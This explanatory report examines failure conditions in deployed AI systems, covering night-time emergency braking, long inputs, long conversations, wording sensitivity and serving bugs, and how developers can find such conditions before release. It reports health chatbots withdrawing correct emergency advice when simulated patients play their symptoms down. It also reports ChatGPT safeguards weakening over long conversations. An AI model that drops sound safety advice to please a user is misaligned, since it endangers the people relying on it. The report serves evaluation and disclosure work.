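# Disclosing the specific conditions under which deployed AI systems fail

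## What is a failure condition, and why do average scores hide it?

A failure condition is a describable circumstance in which an AI system fails much more often than it does otherwise, even if it works well nearly all the time. The system can be a car's emergency brake, a medical chatbot or a general-purpose language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers in text).

Failure conditions can include night-time lighting, a user's phrasing, and context length, which is the amount of text a language model receives at once. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three cars at a mannequin on a crossing after dark, and two of the cars did not slow at all when the mannequin wore reflective strips. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) found that health chatbots on WhatsApp correctly told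 simulated patients to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the patient played the symptoms down without adding any new fact. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models and found that they could still look up a fact in a very long input, but got worse at following a series of changes, such as which cup a ball is under after many swaps.

### The arithmetic of averages

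Three numbers describe a failure condition. The conditional failure rate is the share of uses within the condition that end in failure. Exposure is how often the condition occurs in real use. The share of failures is the fraction of all the system's failures that occur within the condition. A rare condition can have a high failure rate but a small share of failures, as when a camera misreads an uncommon road sign nearly every time but makes most of its errors elsewhere.

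Researchers who audit image classifiers use much the same definition. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) expresses it as an inequality, e(with attribute) ≫ e(without attribute), where e is the error rate on a set of images. The sign ≫ means "much greater than", but nobody has set a threshold for it. An error rate 100 times the normal one would clearly count as a failure condition, and one only 1.2 times normal hardly would.

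Suppose people use a system 1,000,000 times, and the condition holds in 0.2% of those uses. The system fails 80% of the time when the condition holds and 0.5% of the time otherwise.

| | Uses | Failure rate | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the condition | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 | 24% |
| Elsewhere | 998,000 | 0.5% | 4,990 | 76% |
| All uses | 1,000,000 | 0.66% | 6,590 | 100% |

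The condition accounts for 0.2% of uses and about 24% of failures, yet the overall failure rate is only 0.66%. The overall rate is an average weighted by how often each kind of use occurs, so the condition's 80% failure rate adds only 0.16 percentage points. If the developer reduced the condition's failure rate to the ordinary 0.5%, the overall success rate would rise from 99.34% to 99.5%, which few people would notice. A test on 1,000 randomly drawn uses would contain about two from the condition, and roughly one such test in seven would contain none.

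Exposure is also an average across people. Someone who repairs cars at the roadside at night may encounter the condition on every shift, so the relevant number for that person is close to 80%.

Emergency braking systems that detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. On dark roads the effect is negligible, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The overall reduction therefore comes mostly from the hours when fewer of these fatal crashes happen. In medical imaging, this problem is called "hidden stratification", a term that *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. A classifier can have excellent overall accuracy and still consistently miss a rare, aggressive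 type of cancer.

### What does not count as a failure condition

Any imperfect system makes some mistakes at random, meaning that nobody could have predicted which uses would go wrong. If the 6,590 failures were spread evenly over the million uses, the overall rate would still be 0.66%, but there would be no specific circumstance to warn anyone about. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails randomly at the same rate. They therefore run each task several times. If a task succeeds with frequency p, its consistency is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

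Users would want to know whether an 80% conditional failure rate means that four inputs in five fail every time or that every input fails four times in five (a consistency of 0.36). Retrying a failed input is useless in the first case, but in the second it may well work by the third attempt.

A subgroup of test cases can also look like a failure condition by chance, and anyone who combines enough attributes will find one that does. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) shows a subgroup, defined by a search program using three attributes, with a 93% error rate in a test of long-document reading. The paper treats such subgroups as unconfirmed candidate failure conditions.

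It is harder to tell a failure condition from general weakness at a task. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, the Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, against 2% for the Subaru Forester. Those rates suggest that the Honda and Mazda are bad at detecting people at night in general, but reflective strips did make the Mazda's performance worse. Using low beams on an unlit road, it slowed by 30% for a mannequin in black and not at all for one in reflective strips. The failure condition is night if "elsewhere" means daytime driving, but reflective strips if it means encounters with other pedestrians at night.

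An attack is different again, because someone constructs the input to make the system fail. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks and study natural variation and incidental faults, and the same distinction is useful here. The patients Mittal and colleagues simulated push back on medical advice because they are frightened, cannot afford the care or do not want to lose a day's work, so the failure can occur without anyone being malicious. If an attacker exploits the same flaw, it is also a security problem.

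A system can "reliably fail" under some condition without failing every time. In the Kenyan deployment that Mittal and colleagues tested, the chatbot at first failed to keep to its emergency advice in 7 of 9 scenarios where the user played symptoms down. If the nine scenarios are taken as a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The early rounds also had a fault that carried the chatbot's memory over from one simulated patient to the next. Still, even 40% would be far too high for a pregnant woman with bleeding. A much lower rate can also count as reliable failure. If a system fails in 2% of uses under some circumstance and in 0.01% elsewhere, the circumstance multiplies the risk by 200, more than in the worked example.

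The way researchers measure failure can itself create an apparent failure condition. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases in 16 variants each. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of those 33 responses. The tool missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses about textbook cases such as stroke, so "emergencies" would be much too broad a name for the failure condition.

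Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, then objected that the test required models to answer with one of four letters. On the team's own asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. When the team reran the original 60 cases on six models, free-text answers did slightly worse on average than letter answers, at 78.7% against 81.8%. The team did not test ChatGPT Health, so this work does not overturn its recorded failures on asthma. But the dispute shows why an evaluator has to check that a failure condition occurs in real use and not only in the test.

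### Four kinds of condition

The oldest kind of failure condition is a feature of the physical surroundings, such as light, weather, road layout or clothing. Teslas, for example, have crashed in sun glare, fog and dust. Otago Daily Times' *Autonomous cars are safer in some conditions* reported that automated vehicles were 5.25 times as prone to accidents as human drivers at dawn or dusk, though safer in most situations. That figure compares machines with people, so it is not strictly a conditional failure rate. Failure conditions also change as products change. In tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, pedestrian braking avoided no night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% of them in 2025, according to AAA's *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025). High-visibility clothing helped some of the newer systems but made others miss the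 pedestrian completely, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. A general warning about emergency braking would therefore overstate the risk for some cars and understate it for others.

The second kind of condition is the form of the input, which for language models largely means wording. Across eight models and three benchmarks, *The Wording Effect* (2026) found that accuracy on the same problems varied by 74.7 percentage points on average between valid phrasings. We can name a condition here because the losses were concentrated in particular types of rewording. Inconsistency alone is not enough to identify a condition, since scattered errors can also produce it. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) reports good average accuracy but near-zero consistency in nine open models, counting a case as consistent only if the model answers every variant correctly. But a case can have more than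 50 yes-or-no variants, and a model that got each one right 95% of the time, independently, would get 54 in a row right only about 6% of the time. Rewording is also not a weak point everywhere. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), the stronger models coped well with surface changes to school maths problems, while all four models broke down under conflicting instructions.

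Whether a system fails can depend on the extra content in a message as well as its wording. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe a patient who has thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis-line banner in 16 of 16 responses to that patient, but in 0 of 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. Five further scenarios revealed no clear rule for when the banner appears, so this known failure has no usable description.

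A third kind of failure condition is length or duration of use. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but length itself may not be the cause of such failures. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes the loss in performance to length itself, based on tests of five models on four tasks. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of neutral text did not reduce a small model's performance, but material resembling the answer did. In the cup-swapping task of Yen and colleagues, a longer input also contains more swaps to follow, so length and number of steps increase together. The studies used different models and tasks, so each may be right about the ones it tested. The cause matters to users because it affects whether they should shorten their inputs or remove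 material that resembles the answer.

The last kind is in the software and hardware that run the model, where users cannot see it. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. At the worst hour, a routing error affected 16% of requests to one model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Even without a bug, the same model can give different answers on different machines. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) cites accuracy swings of up to 9% caused by changes in the number and type of processors and in how many requests they handle together.

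### What the developer knows, or could know

A failure condition may be known to the developer, discoverable with reasonable effort, or unknown. The Claude bugs moved between these states within weeks. Users began complaining in August, but at first the complaints looked like normal variation. On September 12, Anthropic announced in an incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

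People can identify a failure condition without knowing its cause. After the IIHS tests, it was still unclear why the Honda and Mazda systems struggled with reflective clothing (Carrier Management, 2025), but a driver or regulator can act on the result anyway.

A developer can remain ignorant of failure conditions that testing could find simply by waiting for complaints. Mittal and colleagues argue that user feedback would rarely reveal their chatbots' failure, because a user who wants to hear that the bleeding is nothing will rate the reassuring answer as helpful. Each round of simulated conversations took a few hours. Two of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the method, so they have an interest in reporting a short time, but even several days would be a small effort.

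Here, a failure condition is unknown if the developer has not found it and a reasonable search would not have found it either. Nobody can give a current example, and past ones tend to look obvious once someone has described them. Judging whether a developer could have found a condition therefore means asking which tests were practical at the time.

### Who needs the information

Users can change what they do if a failure condition is described specifically enough. They can drive without counting on the brake at night, start a fresh conversation, or stop arguing with a chatbot that has just told them to go to hospital. Without such a description, they may not even be able to tell whose fault a failure is. When the coding tool Claude Code got worse in early 2026, users complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, Fortune (2026) reported, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

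Businesses that build on a model can often fix a failure condition themselves. The Kenyan team rewrote its chatbot's instructions and stopped the software from closing a conversation while an urgent concern was unresolved. The chatbot then kept to its advice in every scenario where the user played down symptoms. Regulators can compare products, look for the same condition in similar systems and, where the law allows, require a fix.

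Failure conditions also affect people who never use the system and will not read its manual. US government agencies advise pedestrians to wear reflective material at night, and Kidd thinks they should continue even though the strips did not help two of the three cars, Streetsblog USA (2025) reported. Human drivers do recognise the strips. A pedestrian cannot tell which braking system is approaching, but an employer who knew about the condition could close a lane instead of relying on roadside workers' vests.

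## Which conditions make current language models fail?

Long inputs, long conversations, certain phrasings and faults in the serving system (the software and hardware that run a model for its users) have all made deployed language models fail. The evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others. Much of it concerns models that developers have since replaced, so the age of a result matters nearly as much as its size.

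### Long inputs

Models that accept a million tokens or more at once score almost perfectly on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a researcher hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. But the hidden sentence usually repeats words from the question, so a model can pass by matching words.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes harder versions of this test on 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model has less to read, and it benefits commercially if people believe that long inputs do harm. But it published its code. In the basic design, the researchers kept the question and the needle fixed and changed only the amount of other text. They tried 8 input lengths and 11 needle positions, and made 194,480 model calls.

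Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle (the passage containing the answer) was less similar to the question. The models did well with the same loosely matching needles in short documents, so the matching was not too hard. The needle's position did not notably affect accuracy.

Chroma's results give some support to both sides of the dispute over whether length itself or competing material lowers accuracy. Filler alone lowered accuracy. Adding a near miss, such as a professor's writing advice when the question was about a classmate's, lowered it further, and four near misses were worse than one. But the filler was not neutral, as Chroma asked about writing advice because the essays it used as filler often discuss writing. Models did significantly better when the answer hidden in those essays was on an unrelated topic, although the same comparison with scientific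 papers as filler showed almost no difference.

One result fits neither explanation. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the filler essays than when it left them in their original order. Chroma does not explain what causes this or the general decline.

Faced with near misses, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A user would notice the first kind of failure much more easily. In a test with 306 questions about past chats, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the chat history did not give the dates of two events. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and every model did better when it received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Step-by-step reasoning, where available, improved results on both the full and the shortened histories, but a gap between them remained. This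 comparison changes both the length of the input and the task, since a model with the full history has to search it as well as answer.

Agents read more and more text as they work, so long inputs are a bigger problem for them. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave seven models 15 office-type tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails and entering them in a spreadsheet. The researchers kept the instructions the same but added more courses, emails or products. They measured the size of the material as the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything relevant. Each model attempted 75 versions of the tasks at each size, and a script checked whether the final result was right. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by five of the models.

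| Model | Context window (tokens) | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

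For Claude Opus 4.5, the failure rate rises from 4% at the smallest size to 66% at 128,000 tokens. With 75 attempts per cell, a figure near 50% could be off by about 11 points either way, and probably by more because the attempts share 15 underlying tasks. Small differences between models could therefore be due to chance, but the rise in failures with size is far too large for that.

Part of the decline occurred because the test software cut off the oldest text when a run outgrew a model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). At the 128,000-token size, Claude Opus 4.5 used about 433,000 tokens per run, more than twice its window. But GPT-5.2 used about 141,000 and Gemini 3 Flash about 101,000, both well inside their windows, and their success rates were still 33 and 43 points lower than at the smallest size.

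A larger workspace also gives the agent more work to do. In one task the agent had to find every product in an online shop that met certain criteria. The shop had more than 200 products, but the agent fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. It could not have made that mistake in a shop with 50 products. *LOCA-bench* therefore measures the effect of a large workspace more than the effect of length alone. The effect of a large workspace is arguably what someone needs to know before giving an agent a large folder. Other failures look more like trouble with length, as when one agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46.

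The software around a model changes these rates a great deal. When Zeng and colleagues let agents write short programs that processed the data and returned only the result, GPT-5.2's success rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 also reached 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of this method, but only 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, where it launched helper agents without giving them the tools they needed. A failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on long inputs would therefore be incomplete without naming the software used.

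The models in *LOCA-bench* all date from 2025. Yen and colleagues still found a decline on some long inputs in 2026. But the percentages in the table should not be applied to models released since the summer of 2026, because newer models may fail at larger sizes or on fewer kinds of task.

### Long conversations

OpenAI made the best-known statement about long conversations in August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute mental crises. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. OpenAI's example was that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not give a failure rate or say after how many messages users should expect trouble.

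In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations. OpenAI based the set on real situations but picked those most likely to make a model fail, and it warned that error rates on its tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The real failure rate in long conversations could therefore be well below 5%.

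The October model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time on a different set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the August version. The 91% and the 95% for long conversations come from different cases, so they don't show that long conversations are safer. Measuring the effect of length requires making the same request early and late in a conversation. OpenAI reported that the October model's safety held up better as conversations asking for self-harm instructions grew longer. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which lists before-and-after scores for 13 categories of disallowed content, has no category for long conversations.

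OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not include how many of those conversations become long, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many people encounter the failure condition.

The next update, in May 2026, is harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), "safe-response performance" in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rate, and the 50% has at least three possible meanings:

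- If the share of safe responses became one and a half times as large, it can have been at most 67% before, because it cannot exceed 100% afterwards.
- If the share rose by 50 percentage points, it can have been at most 50% before.
- If the number of unsafe responses halved, the starting rate could have been anything, including 95%.

Under either of the first two readings, the model failed at least a third of these tests before the update. That would be consistent with the October figure, since these tests were different and OpenAI designed them to be hard.

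The two updates may also concern different problems. In August 2025 OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, but it published no experiment testing this. The May 2026 work deals with requests that look harmless unless the model connects them with signs of distress from much earlier. Starting a new chat could help with the first problem but would make the second worse, because the model would no longer see the earlier signs. To address this, OpenAI has a separate model write short "safety summaries" in rare high-risk cases and carries them over to later conversations for a limited time. On GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at that point, OpenAI measured improvements across separate conversations of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others, but again gave no starting rate.

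OpenAI was still working on this problem in 2026 and called it a long-term challenge. These figures all come from OpenAI. They support the claim that its models improved, but they do not show how the chance of failure at message 200 compares with the chance at message 2.

### Phrasing

The main evidence that wording affects medical advice comes from *The Medium is the Message*, a June 2025 paper by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They altered patients' messages in nine ways that should make no medical difference. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put everything in capitals or lower case, swapped or removed the patient's gender, and made the tone more uncertain or more "colourful" (dramatic and expressive). They recorded whether four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, advised the patient to manage at home,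 see a clinician or have a test.

Language models often give different answers to the same message, so the team also ran the unaltered messages repeatedly and subtracted the changes that occurred anyway. Colourful language changed the advice on whether a patient could manage at home 12.9 percentage points more often than repetition alone. The increase was 9.8 points for uncertain language, 7.0 for typos, 6.4 for extra spaces and 5.4 for capitals. More seriously, the rate at which models withdrew needed care rose by about 4 points on average. In a separate test on 1,333 cases, where one AI played the patient and another the doctor, small changes of format or gender reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points.

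These results call for caution, partly because a small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages for tone and gender and also recorded what every answer advised, although the researchers checked its work by hand. Gourabathina and colleagues also say they aimed to show that advice changes, and do not claim that any particular alteration will reliably have a particular effect. Nine very different alterations all have an effect of 5 to 13 points, and only colourful language stands out, so general instability describes the results better than nine separate failure conditions.

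A colourful tone stood out again a year later in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which ten physicians and five models judged the same kinds of altered case. No physician saw two versions of one case. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases, at 91.7% against 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the tone became colourful, which more than doubled its error rate from about 8% to 18%. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 15.9 points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model that had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, never lost more than 3.6 points.

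A more dramatic message may describe a sicker patient, in which case a model would be right to change its advice. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict had stayed the same. Averaged over four alterations of tone and gender, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' own accuracy changed by less than a point, but that is partly because the team had selected cases where their majority verdict was stable.

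The two studies disagree on the direction of the error. The 2025 study emphasised patients who wrongly received less care. In the 2026 study, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. The models differed, and the 2025 measure of reduced care counted changes in only one direction. A warning that "emotional language leads to under-treatment" would therefore be right for some models and wrong for others. The evidence better supports a warning that emotional language makes the advice less reliable.

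The second study appeared in September 2026, but the five models it tested, including GPT-4o, were old by then, so it doesn't show whether the latest models have the same weakness with tone. A newer model, GPT-5.2, showed a related weakness in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' asthma test, where its advice depended on the answer format.

Neither medical study explains why wording matters. One proposed explanation is that models learn to associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject, and then respond to the pattern rather than the meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Where is Paris located?", which a model correctly answers with "France". It reports that a model also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of adverb, verb, name and verb.

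To test the idea, the team trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact, such as a country or a musical genre, always came in its own sentence pattern. The largest model then completed 94% of facts correctly in their own pattern and 40% in a pattern that belonged to another type. Its accuracy was still 93% when the team kept the right pattern but replaced key words with their opposites. The models did not rely on grammar alone, since accuracy was only 13% to 24% when the team filled the right pattern with random words, as in the Paris example. These results are good evidence that a model can learn to rely on sentence patterns. But the researchers deliberately built the link between patterns and fact types into the training data, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training creates one.

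The evidence from models that people actually use is weaker. Shaib and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether texts were positive or negative, after replacing some words with synonyms. Its accuracy was 69% with "familiar" sentence patterns and 36% with "unfamiliar" ones. But the researchers could not see GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it had not. They should therefore have expected lower accuracy on unfamiliar patterns whatever the cause. The result confirms that GPT-4o is sensitive to how a question is worded, but does not show why. The researchers call their GPT-4o results speculative, and they did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

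Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT co-wrote all three studies, so they are not fully independent of one another. Other work, including *The Wording Effect*, supports the finding that wording changes answers. The evidence for the explanation based on sentence patterns comes mainly from the OLMo-2 experiment.

### Faults in the serving system

A model can also get worse for some users without anyone changing the model. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware, through its own interface and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping bugs from August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates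 code for the chips, sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word.

The routing error began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them. When Anthropic first announced the problem on September 9, it said that "a small percentage" of requests were affected (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). That was fair for most of August, but not for the last days of the month.

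The share of people affected was even larger, with about 30% of Claude Code users having at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too, so one user could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none. The rate of misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service. Users could not see which server had answered them, so they could not have described the condition themselves, even by comparing notes.

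Anthropic gave several reasons why finding the causes took weeks. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one problem. Its standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples to study.

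Similar faults continued in 2026. In January, mismatched server settings overloaded some machines and caused about two hours of errors, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). An error message at least tells users that something is wrong. The faults behind the spring's complaints about Claude Code were harder to notice, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product:

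- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It reversed this on April 7 after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

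The bug in idle sessions caused failures under a clear condition, when a user came back after an hour away. Anthropic had meant to delete the model's old reasoning once at that point, but the software deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw repetition, forgetfulness and odd decisions. Anyone who had known the condition could have avoided the bug by starting a new session after a long break. Anthropic fixed it on April 10, but its account does not include the share of sessions affected.

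This bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Few tests leave a session idle for an hour, and a separate change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid the bug in most of the sessions where engineers might have seen it. They needed more than a week to confirm the cause. When Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty code and the code it interacted with, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

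## How can developers find failure conditions before users do?

Developers can find many failure conditions before release by looking for what known errors have in common, changing one feature of an input at a time, testing features in combination, or having a program search for failures. None of these methods can show that developers have found every condition.

### Why random tests miss rare conditions

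If a condition has exposure p, the chance that n randomly chosen tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a condition occurs in one use in 10,000, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 63% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tests.

Developers also learn very little from encountering the condition once. Suppose the system fails 80% of the time in this condition and 0.5% of the time elsewhere. The 10,000 tests would produce about 50 ordinary failures and, on average, 0.8 failures from the condition. Developers would probably need to see at least three failures from the condition to recognise a pattern, and the chance of that is only 5%. But if people use the system a million times a day, the condition causes about 80 failures daily.

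The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. For example, more of the same tests would probably not have found the Claude Code bug in idle sessions, because that condition almost never occurred in testing.

### Grouping known errors

"Slice discovery" means searching test results for a group of inputs that share a feature and have a high error rate. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers. Some classifiers trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, so they often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. Hospital records may not include whether an X-ray shows a drain, so a developer can't just sort the errors by that feature.

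*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding groups of images on which a model performs poorly. The program first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. It then groups images that have similar embeddings and similar errors. Finally, it converts text into the same kind of numbers to look for a phrase that describes each group. In 1,235 settings where the researchers already knew of a weak group, the method found it in 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

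d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, searched a model's own internal representation of its inputs for regions with high average error. One region contained product reviews in Spanish, which a model trained only on English consistently classed as negative. Another contained poorly lit photographs of Black faces. The researchers made each region cover at least 2% of the images or 5% of the other data, because they could see no common feature in much smaller ones. The rare groups in the *Domino* tests also made up 1% to 10% of their class. Neither study therefore shows that slice discovery works for a condition with an exposure of one in 10,000, and no method of sorting errors can find a condition that the tests never included.

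People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a group. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photos and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on new photos that matched it. Of the descriptions, 73% were correct for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from a rival program, PlaneSpot, and 35% for a random selection of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant.

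Students' descriptions were no more reliable for groups that looked more uniform. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two programs' groups overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the programs select for errors. A set of missed stop signs in snow looks convincing even if the detector recognises most stop signs in snow. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that instead collects all the examples matching a description, including the successes, which a developer needs to confirm a suspected condition.

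Language models have made the first step easier. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked what they had in common. They compared its descriptions with known failure patterns, which were school maths skills or exam subjects where the model was wrong at least a third of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's descriptions scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and test, while an earlier method based on embeddings scored at most 3.25. Descriptions that scored 4 were generally detailed enough to use, but those that scored 3 often left out something important. The scoring did not penalise invented patterns, so it does not show how many false leads a developer would have to check.

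A model can also read failures one at a time and keep a running list of error types. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 297 failures, and the best models identified the same problem as a human reader in about two thirds of cases. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach on about 7,000 failures from 83 models and arrived at 17 types, including "computation error" and "missing required element". These types describe what went wrong but not when, so a user who learns that a model makes computation errors still does not know which questions to avoid. A developer would have to look for circumstances that failures of the same type share.

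People can help find failure conditions without labelling every error. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used a program to select the errors whose grouping was most uncertain, and had an annotator label only those. On several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, this method achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

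### Changing a feature that should not matter

Developers often have no list of correct answers to test against. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two outputs from the same system. The tester takes an input, changes one feature, and checks whether the two outputs follow a rule that should hold whatever the right answer is. For example, adding blank spaces to a patient's message should not change the medical advice. Other rules restrict only the direction of change. Adding a serious symptom, for instance, should never make the advice less urgent.

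The MIT experiments with altered patient messages and the tests with simulated patients who played down their symptoms both worked this way. Both tested language models, but the method also works for a car's camera. A tester can darken a recorded scene or change a pedestrian's coat and check whether the car still detects the person.

The procedure is simple:

1. Choose a set of ordinary inputs and one alteration.
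2. Run the original inputs several times to measure how often the output changes by itself.
3. Run the altered inputs and subtract the changes that would have occurred anyway.
4. Repeat this for other alterations, and look for any that cause many more changes than the rest.

An alteration that causes many more changes than the others is a candidate failure condition. If they all cause a similar number of changes, the system is probably just unstable.

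A system that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass a metamorphic test, and testers can only vary the features of the input they think of. The rule that the answer should stay the same can also be wrong, as when a more dramatic message comes from a sicker patient.

### Testing combinations

Some failures occur only when an input combines two features. For example, adding normal laboratory results to a message about suicidal thoughts stopped ChatGPT Health from showing its crisis banner. A tester who tried the two features separately would have missed this.

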